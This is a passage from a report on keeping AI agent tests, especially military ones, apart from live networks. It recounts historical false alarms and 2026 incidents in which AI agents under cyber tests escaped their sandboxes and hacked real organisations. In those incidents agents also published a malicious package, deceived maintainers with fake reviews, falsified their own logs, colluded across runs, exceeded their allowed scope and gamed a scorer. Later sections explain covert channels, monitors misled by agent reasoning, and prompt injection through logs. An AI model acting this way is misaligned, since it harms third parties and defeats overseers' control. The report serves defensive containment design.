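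When one of the officers challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, the air force said the crew had known that the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to the junction box, which carries launch commands, and had failed to detach them. Detaching the connectors lets crews practise a launch on the real controls without being able to fire. The dismissed officer argued that he had been trained in maintenance but not operations, which, if true, means the failure began with his training.

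### What failed in each case

| Main failure | Case | How it became live |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Data from a test scenario reached the live warning display |
| Network separation | PAVE PAWS West, 5 March 1980 | A computer treated a simulated target as real, and the site could send it to NORAD |
| Network separation | NORAD, 6 June 1980 | Staff reproduced a fault while the system was still sending messages to command posts |
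| Message format | NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Line checks looked like attack warnings once a chip changed the zeros |
| Equipment mode | Satellite test, 6 March 1980 | A switch in the wrong position sent test data as real |
| Equipment mode | Taiwan, 2016 | The crew ran a drill in combat mode with a live missile |
| Physical disconnection | India, 2022 | The crew left the missiles' combat connectors attached |
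| Procedure | Hawaii, 2018 | A confusing drill led an officer to send a live alert that nobody else had to approve |

The categories overlap. Hawaii also had a problem with equipment mode, since one program sent both test and real alerts, and people departed from procedure in Taiwan and India as well. A breach of procedure is a poor explanation by itself, because almost any accident involves one and it is easier to dismiss an officer than to redesign a launcher. Sagan similarly criticises the NORAD investigations, arguing that officials blamed cheap chips or individual mistakes and were reluctant to admit that the organisation had designed parts of the system badly.

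Test environments are better judged by how many mistakes it would take to turn a test into a live event. In Taiwan, one wrong mode setting removed the main distinction between a drill and an attack. NORAD's off-site facility protected live systems much better, because an engineer there could run the wrong scenario or set a switch incorrectly without the result appearing on a live screen. An AI agent under test needs at least that much protection, because it chooses its own steps.

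In the NORAD cases, officers limited the damage by checking the warnings against satellites and radars whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. This would have been much harder if the test had also fed false data into the sensors' own reports, as a realistic test of an AI intelligence agent might have to.

We can't tell from these sources how often tests on live systems go wrong, because they don't give the total number of tests, including those in which nothing happened. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, but sensors had prompted these by picking up a physical event or by changing position or configuration, so the figure is not a count of tests. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960,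 but this is also a count of alarms, not tests.

The count of errors is incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of these incidents before June 1980. The known cases are also the ones most likely to attract attention, because aircraft took off, a missile left its launcher or a whole state received an alert. The two errors of March 1980 triggered no action outside the warning system, and the memos about them stayed secret for years. Other armed forces may have had many similar near misses that they never published.

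## What did AI agents do when their test environments were not sealed?

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached the internet and broke into the computers of real organisations. The cases described here were all civilian tests of hacking ability, run by AI companies, a contractor and a British government institute. They matter for military testing because the agents, unlike NORAD's computers, searched on their own for ways to reach their targets.

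All the tests used some form of capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a system to get a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

The agents got out of their test environments in three ways. At Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, they used an internet connection that nobody realised was open. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), they used internet access that staff had granted on purpose. At OpenAI, they got out through an internal service they were permitted to use.

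### An open connection nobody knew about

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

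All six runs took place in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had not limited where it could look for the flag. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online.

In the four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented business. Irregular normally checks that no real company uses an invented name, but this time its engineers missed a little-known web domain, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then discovered the real company's website, broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

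A different model, Claude Mythos 5, found a document telling the employees of another invented company to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Registering there required an email address, so Claude searched for a phone number to get one and tried to find money to pay for it. It eventually found an email provider that PyPI accepted and published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Its scanner leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter the company's live database.

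In the third incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the task. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for the target elsewhere and broke into another company's systems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. But the earliest dated from April, so a break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

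The review also missed a January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. The agent had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command for giving up. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity, which leaves the total at four incidents in seven runs.

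Other companies' models also got out of Irregular's environment. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the name of an invented target. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during an Irregular test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular says all these disclosures stem from the same underlying problem. They are therefore poor evidence of how often isolation fails in general, but they show how one mistake by a shared contractor can affect several customers.

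### Three Claude models and the signs of a real target

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models mistaking real targets for simulated ones. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a real website could look simulated, especially if the evaluators had said there was no internet access. But the three models in the July disclosure behaved differently once evidence accumulated that the targets were real.

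Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but it attacked the site in all four runs. It treated the site as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and never properly reconsidered. It took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. When real scanners installed the package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

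The research model ran many checks on whether the internet was real and concluded it was in a sealed replica. About 600 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

The research model was also the newest of the three, and Anthropic cautiously suggested in July that more advanced models might respond better. A longer assessment, updated in September, makes this less convincing. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome therefore looks lucky, although the model might have stopped later in some of the other replays.

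The researchers also edited the transcripts to find out what would have stopped each model.

| Model | Edits that made a large difference | Edits that made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access cut the rate of action against the real site from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero | A record showing that the site belonged to a business several years old |
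| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route | Strong hints that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates |
| Research model | Inserting the statement that the target was real into its reasoning made it stop every time | Leaving the real company's name in place, as in the original run |

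In 22% of the replays with the explicit statement, Mythos 5 still looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

Mythos 5 could usually recognise evidence of real systems when it saw that evidence outside the run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. Something about the long run, in which the model had already committed to a plan, made it read the same evidence differently.

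A reminder about scope also became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a warning in the opening instructions would probably have offered little protection.

The model's explanations could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's AI-based monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the system flagged about half.

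Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It describes the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and recklessness. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. The replays were also limited because they started from transcripts that already contained harmful actions and used another AI model to simulate some of the systems' responses.

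The same mistake could occur in a military test. Evaluators might tell a targeting agent that its database is a copy, but someone might leave a connection to the real database open. The agent could then mistake real records for copies. A prompt like the one Rivera and colleagues used, which presented the consequences as real, avoids this mistake, but the connection would still be open.

### Internet access granted on purpose

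AISI gave its agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their task was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

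In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the attempt. The agent emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When somebody publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review. In its reasoning, it planned to delay that review by a few minutes so the two posts would not look coordinated.

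A maintainer refused the code. Another person, who suspected malware, opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI also can't say how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Internet access let the agents reach outside their tests and also affect one another, although each was supposed to be working on its own run. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

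AISI noticed the activity much sooner than Anthropic had noticed its own incidents. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the institute's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and its activity might have gone unnoticed for longer over an ordinary connection.

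Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

### A permitted service that became the way out

OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal service that could fetch material from the internet. The sandboxes were therefore isolated only if the service blocked every request it was not meant to carry out.

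OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw in each target. Any other approach would supposedly fail the test.

The first warning signs came during training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, some had used the service to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw an agent do so around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service.

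A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service and made it unavailable. OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

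On 8 July, agents began using another, previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected agents misusing OpenAI's internal systems, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect the activity that began on 8 July, and 22 days had passed since the June alert. That alert worked, and the responders correctly identified its source, but they did not treat what they found as a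 reason to stop the test, so more sensors would not necessarily have helped in June.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

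Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, and they wanted to learn how it worked. OpenAI apparently used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI's report gives more weight to another motive, the search for ready-made solutions. The two explanations are compatible, since in a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts.

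Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Some falsified the record of their own actions to try to deceive the imagined scorer. The researchers found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. To read so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis may contain errors they did not catch.

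### What would the rates imply for 10,000 runs?

AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about 8.2%. At that rate, agents would overstep in about 820 of 10,000 runs and take about 1,560 unsanctioned actions in those runs. Anthropic's original figure of 6 in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the expected number of such runs in 10,000 would be 0.4, and the chance of at least one would be roughly 35% if the runs were independent.

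The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts and other actions outside the exercise. Most of AISI's cases would not count under Anthropic's definition. AISI's total also covers runs from a single evaluation in which every agent had internet access, while Anthropic's covers many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained access but did not necessarily have an open connection. The seventh run came from transcripts that the first review had missed, so it can't simply be added to the six.

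AISI's sample is also small. If its 122 runs were independent, the 10 cases would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%, or 450 to 1,400 runs in 10,000. That range is too narrow, because the runs were no longer independent once agents began reusing what others had left behind. The OpenAI incident shows how much agents can influence each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined it. When one agent's discovery helps the next, 10,000 runs might produce no break-ins, or hundreds at once.

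Neither rate can be applied to military agents. The evaluators had told these agents to break into computers. A military agent built for cyber operations would have just as much reason to look for weak passwords, but one that plans supply routes would have much less. The rates also don't measure how often military test environments have an open path.

The results can also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution and ran each of eight models 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute figures are probably too high. The rates also differed about sevenfold between models from one company, so it would be unwise to apply any of them to an unnamed military system.

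Military incidents could also be harder to count, because armed forces can keep them secret, as happened with NORAD's test errors of March 1980.

### Operational failure or model misbehaviour?

On one reading, people made ordinary mistakes and the agents did what they were instructed to do. This reading fits the Irregular incidents best. Anthropic told its models to attack and wrongly told them they were offline. Irregular says the real website lacked common protections and most advanced models would have found it easy to exploit, so it does not consider the models' behaviour especially revealing. Anthropic found no sign that Claude pursued a goal beyond its task, and it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

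The evaluators had also given some agents no workable way to stop without completing the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up but could not. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working option to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. In AISI's tests, mistakes in some instructions led agents to conclude they could not solve the challenge within its scope.

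But impossible tasks do not explain all of this behaviour. AISI reports that in some runs agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody told Mythos 5 to invent reviewers or mislead a maintainer. The OpenAI agents crossed a boundary that their evaluators had tried to enforce, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

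Training probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers had become more common over time. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for results they got this way, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It released a version without that training, partly because employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model behave worse, though it has not found a single root cause.

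The evidence suggests that an open connection was the main cause at Irregular, though the models' behaviour made the consequences worse. At OpenAI, the agents' behaviour was a larger part of the cause because they had to defeat a control to get out. Poor decisions by the staff then gave the agents more time.

Better instructions and training can reduce the risk considerably. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and software from its commercial product. In another of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. But Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 33% of the capture-the-flag runs. An armed force that accepted a weaker boundary because of the sandbox result could badly misjudge the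 risk in tasks like capture-the-flag.

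## How is a test environment separated from live networks?

Methods of separation differ mainly in what has to go wrong before a test can reach a live system. If the test has its own building with no cables leading out, someone has to carry something across. If it runs in a software sandbox on a shared computer, one wrong setting or undiscovered flaw may be enough. After an incident of its own, AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test the boundaries. The methods below are ordered from strongest to weakest by that standard, although most real designs combine several.

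### Separate sites and air gaps

The most thorough method is to give the test its own site and computers, with no network connection to anything outside. NORAD's off-site facility worked this way. An agent at such a site cannot reach the live database, even with a valid password. Nobody can undo the separation by changing a setting, although someone could still connect a cable.

People can still carry files between separated networks on drives and laptops. In 2010, William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that malicious code on a flash drive had got into both classified and unclassified US military networks in 2008. A disk of test results could similarly carry files written by an agent into a live network. Researchers have also sent data between unconnected computers using sound, heat and blinking lights, but these channels are slow and need a receiver at the other end, so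 a borrowed laptop is a bigger worry for most tests.

NORAD's facility would cost more than $60 million in today's money. An air-gapped environment is also inconvenient to run. Staff have to carry in every update and every new batch of data, and the supplier's engineers have to travel to the site to fix anything. These inconveniences give people reasons to set up a connection that is meant to be temporary.

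### One-way links

A one-way link lets fresh data into the test environment without anyone carrying a disk. In a typical design, an optical fibre runs from a transmitter on the live side to a receiver on the test side, and the test side has no light source to send anything back. A firewall rule that allows only one side to open a connection is much weaker, because data can still travel in both directions once the connection is open.

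Most network software relies on replies. A computer sending a file normally waits for confirmation that each piece has arrived and resends whatever got lost. No confirmation can come back over a one-way link, so a program on the sending side has to imitate the replies, and the sender transmits everything several times in case something is lost. If each transmission of a report had an independent 1% chance of failing, sending 20,000 reports once would lose about 200 of them, while sending each one three times would lose an average of 0.02.

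When the one-way link carries data into the test environment, no query or command can leave through it, even if the agent takes over the receiving computer. But the link does not block harmful content from coming in. A genuine intelligence report might contain instructions that an enemy planted for AI systems, and the link would deliver them intact.

The main drawback of a one-way link is that the agent can't request data. In live use it might search for other sightings of the same truck, but in the test it has only what somebody decided to send. The link can't carry results out either. A second link in the opposite direction could, but together the two would amount to a two-way connection between the networks.

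### Cross-domain guards

A cross-domain guard splits each message into fields, checks every field against a list of rules and passes on only what fits. For a position report, the rules might require a valid latitude and longitude, a time, a vehicle type from a fixed list and a classification label that the receiving network is allowed to hold. The guard would reject a program hidden in an attachment, and it can send doubtful messages to a person.

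However, a guard will pass a false message that is in the right format. It can check that a launcher's coordinates are valid, but not that a launcher is there. Guards are therefore a poor choice for connecting a test to a live command system, where the main danger is a well-formed message about something that doesn't exist.

An agent could also hide information in its choice of permitted values. If a message allows 64 vehicle types and 16 priority levels, each message can carry one of 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. A 256-bit access key would fit into 26 ordinary-looking messages. A person or program receiving the messages would have to know the code, but separate runs of OpenAI's agents have already found ways to communicate.

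Staff have to write and maintain rules for every message format, and free text, which language models produce in large quantities, is especially hard to check. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, notes that working at several classification levels adds cost and complexity to test events. The US military's test organisations spread part of this cost by sharing a guard service. *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) 101* (Hudgins and Norman, 2023) describes the service as a permanent, reusable way to move data between unclassified and classified test networks.

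### Networks that block outbound traffic by default

A cheaper option is to keep the test on its own network and have a firewall drop all outgoing traffic except what a short list of rules permits. Each rule typically names a source, a destination and a type of traffic. If staff forget a rule, they notice because something in the test stops working, whereas on a network that permits everything by default, a forgotten rule leaves open a path that nobody may notice for months.

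Cutting test environments off from the internet by default has become standard advice since the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It says that cyber evaluations should have no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the test environment. Anthropic also set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding the fine-grained network controls already used in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges.

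The weak points are the permitted connections, as OpenAI found with its package service. Name lookups are another common gap. When a computer looks up "x7k2.example.org", the request can pass through several servers to one run by the owner of example.org, and "x7k2" can be a piece of stolen data. The test network therefore needs its own name server that answers only for names inside the test.

The equipment is cheap, but the rules need constant attention because any new tool may require an exception, and the people requesting exceptions are usually in a hurry.

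### Software sandboxes

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides sandbox isolation into three parts. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use, host isolation prevents it from taking over the computer running the sandbox, and network isolation controls what it can contact. A sandbox can be strong in one of these and weak in another. At Irregular, for example, the agents had no need to attack the host because the network was open.

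The simplest sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that core can let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and shares only the layer that imitates the hardware, which leaves less to attack, but it needs more memory and starts more slowly. AISI supports both in its toolkit and recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

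According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, an agent sandboxed in a virtual machine can start its own containers but cannot see or control those on the host. If a user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host, so the agent won't find it even by searching every file in the sandbox.

AISI's testing software, Inspect, also runs outside the sandbox. It passes the model's requests in as commands, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model. AISI warns that an agent might one day attack Inspect through the output it sends back. A more ordinary risk is a programming mistake. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, tool calls run in the main evaluation process, and work such as shell commands runs in the sandbox because the tool sends it there. An "update target record" tool written without that step would run outside the sandbox and could change real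 records even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

It is unclear how often agents defeat a properly configured sandbox. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had used several configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents, however, found previously unknown flaws in a service that was part of their boundary. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation.

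Sandboxes need few resources, so evaluators can run thousands of them and reset each one after use. This makes them useful inside a stronger boundary, where they stop one run from interfering with another, but they are a poor choice as the only barrier between an agent and a weapon.

### The US military's test networks

The Pentagon has networks built for testing, but they are not fully separate from live networks. The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC), a programme that dates from 2006, has two networks linking laboratories, ranges and simulators so that testers can check whether equipment in different places works together.

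The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability's Secret network is always on and runs over a research network, the Secret Defense Research and Engineering Network, rather than over SIPRNet, the military's operational network for Secret information. However, the Test Resource Management Center's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability* (2024) states that the test network exchanges traffic with sites on other networks of the same classification, including SIPRNet.

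Hudgins and Norman explain that the programme controls these exchanges with special routers and firewalls that work from a schedule. The equipment lets traffic pass only if the laboratory's address, port and protocol are on the schedule, and blocks all other traffic by default.

The schedule greatly reduces the number of paths open at any moment, but whether a test is isolated depends on what the laboratory at the other end connects to. A filter of this kind also can't distinguish simulated missile data from real data, so it would have let through the PAVE PAWS West test data that reached NORAD in March 1980.

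Sharing a permanent network saves a lot of money. Hudgins and Norman report that tests of the F-35 fighter's data links cost 90% less than originally planned, and that a Navy testing programme cut its network costs by 66%. They chose these cases as success stories, so typical savings may be smaller. The network's standing security agreements also let users run unplanned tests. This is convenient for testing a radio, but when an AI agent is tested, officials may have approved the connection years earlier with much more predictable equipment in mind.

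JMETC's other network handles higher classifications and cyber tests. Staff create its links for particular events and can set up isolated sandboxes inside it. The network separates events by classification level, and the National Security Agency has sent a red team to assess it. It is the better model for testing a military agent that might try to escape.

It also connects the sites of the National Cyber Range Complex, where the military practises attacks and defences on copies of networks. The research agency DARPA developed the original range between 2009 and 2012, and *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) calls it a "secure, self-contained facility". Tamburello, then the range's deputy director, wrote in *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (2015) that some tests "cannot or should not occur" on open operational networks because the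 consequences could be catastrophic.

In 2015, the range could imitate a network of about 40,000 machines and run four events at once at different classification levels. After each event, staff returned all the equipment to a known clean state, even if it had been exposed to unfamiliar malicious code. The same reset would suit equipment used to test an agent that might have left files or notes for later runs.

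The range has since grown from one facility into several. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes multiple sites joined by the JMETC network, and Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* adds that staff can extend the range to remote locations. The expansion gives more people access to realistic tests, but each remote site also adds more boundary to control.

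Test networks are under pressure to connect more systems. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, in DOT&E's report for the 2025 financial year, calls for test networks that can join sensors to weapons across different networks and classification levels, and supports JMETC's expansion. The request is reasonable because modern forces fight this way, but a network that can connect any sensor to any weapon for a test needs very good control over which sensors and weapons are real.

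### Shared services that rejoin separated systems

Two networks separated by a firewall can still depend on the same services. Administrators share services to save work and often don't think of them as connections. The JMETC Secret network, for instance, offers its users time servers, a name server, software and antivirus updates, file transfer and a link to Amazon's cloud, according to Hudgins and Norman. Testers need most of these services, so the safe arrangement is to run a separate copy of each one inside the test environment and control how material gets into the copy.

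A software repository that fetches packages on request can become a way out of the test environment. Staff can avoid this by filling a fixed copy before the test and then disconnecting it, but evaluators then have to guess which packages the agent will need. An update server can also become a way in, since a compromised one can install software on every machine that accepts its updates.

**Identity and passwords.** If the test environment and the live network share a login system, an administrator's password stolen in the test also works on the live network. The test environment needs its own accounts and its own login server, with no trust relationship between that server and the live network's.

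**Time.** Computers usually get the time from a time server, which requires traffic in both directions. An isolated network can instead use a satellite navigation receiver, which transmits nothing. Separate clocks also let evaluators set a scenario in the past or future. Changing the time on a server shared with live systems could make their security certificates appear to have expired.

A log server that collects records from both the test environment and live networks receives text written by the agent under test. If an analyst uses an AI tool to summarise the logs, an instruction hidden in that text could affect the tool, which may have access to live systems.

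Large models need expensive hardware, so testers and operators may use the same cloud service to run them. The Department of War has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for operational use, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The announcement does not mention a separate service for testing.

When testers and operators share a model, the risk comes from the software around its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights do not change when someone uses the model, so sharing them does not by itself pass information from a tester to an operator. But the service might store conversations in a common memory or offer a search tool connected to live intelligence. A large evaluation could also slow the service down for officers who need it during an operation.

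A sandbox can leak information through its connection to a model. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI researchers put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. At first they blocked all external network access except through internal proxies (relay servers) to the language models. The agent identified AISI from domain names in network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the name-lookup settings. It also obtained more than a thousand names of customised models with one request to the model service, and used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research.

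The researchers restricted the sandbox further after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to get the same information. AISI had asked it to investigate, so this does not show that agents routinely do so unprompted. On a military service, a list of customised models could reveal the names of secret programmes, and the agent might also learn that it was in a test.

The safest solution is to run a copy of the model on hardware inside the test environment. That could be very expensive for the largest models, and some suppliers may refuse to hand over the weights. A separate account on the shared service costs much less, but it needs its own keys and storage and must have no access to live tools. AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, recommends a layer between researchers and model providers that lets an organisation audit requests. Such a layer would record what passed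 through the connection without removing the connection itself.

### Credentials, message formats and stand-in weapons

Blocking paths reduces the chance that a test message will reach a live system. Armed forces can also set up the live system to reject any test message that gets through.

Separate credentials help isolate a test environment from live networks. The National Cyber Range's Eglin site can imitate the military's public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates that proves who sent a message. Testers can then issue their own certificates, which work on the imitation network. A live system that checks these certificates will find that no authority it trusts has signed them.

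Live systems also need a way to reject test messages. Distributed Interactive Simulation, a long-established standard for linking simulators, puts an exercise number at the start of every message. This helps to sort traffic from several exercises, but a receiver that ignores the number will treat all the messages alike. A digital signature is safer if the live system rejects any message without a valid live signature, because a missing or damaged label then can't cause the system to accept a test message as a real order.

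The agent can learn to write orders in the normal format even if the test environment uses a different one. A separate program can wrap each order in the test format and sign it with a test key. The agent should have no access to that program.

Before two systems exchange anything through JMETC's software, engineers write a "data contract" that defines exactly what each may send and receive, and computers enforce it. Hudgins and Norman present these contracts as a way to make equipment work together. The contracts could also help with containment, because if the contract for a test has no "launch" message, the software has no approved way to send one.

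If an agent needs to control a weapon, evaluators can give it a stand-in. The simplest is a program that replies "order accepted" to every command. A better one also imitates delays, refusals and breakdowns. Some tests use hardware-in-the-loop, in which real components, such as a launcher's control unit, operate with a computer that simulates the rest of the weapon. This finds faults that a pure simulation would miss, but someone has to make sure the control unit isn't connected to a real missile. India's accidental missile launch in 2022 happened because a crew had left the missile connected.

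An imitation system also has to keep working throughout the test. If an imitation launcher stops responding, the agent might search for another one, as the research model in one of the 2026 incidents did when its target shut down. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run the test.

### A worked design: the target-recommending agent

Suppose an armed force wants to test how well an agent recommends targets from recent drone reports and intercepted radio messages. The evaluators want to use real reports, but the agent must not be able to change the real target database.

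1. **The live side makes a copy.** Every night, a program exports new reports to a separate computer. An intelligence officer has approved the types of report that may go. A guard removes details that the testers have no clearance to see, such as the names of informants, and rejects anything classified above the test's level.
2. **A one-way link carries the copy into the test.** The sender transmits each report three times. The test side has no means of requesting another one. If the live side sent reports continuously instead of overnight, the same link could support shadow testing.
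3. **The agent works on a closed network.** Its tools run in a virtual machine, and the firewall lets that machine contact only the store of copied reports, which it can read but not change, and the dummy command system. The model runs on hardware inside the boundary, and software outside the virtual machine passes requests between the two. The network has its own clock, name server, accounts and software packages.
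4. **The agent sends its recommendations to the dummy command system.** This is a copy of the real command software with invented units and test certificates. Evaluators play the officers who approve a recommendation, reject it or ask for more evidence. DOT&E has suggested something similar for cyber forces, with digital copies used for testing while the originals stay in operation.
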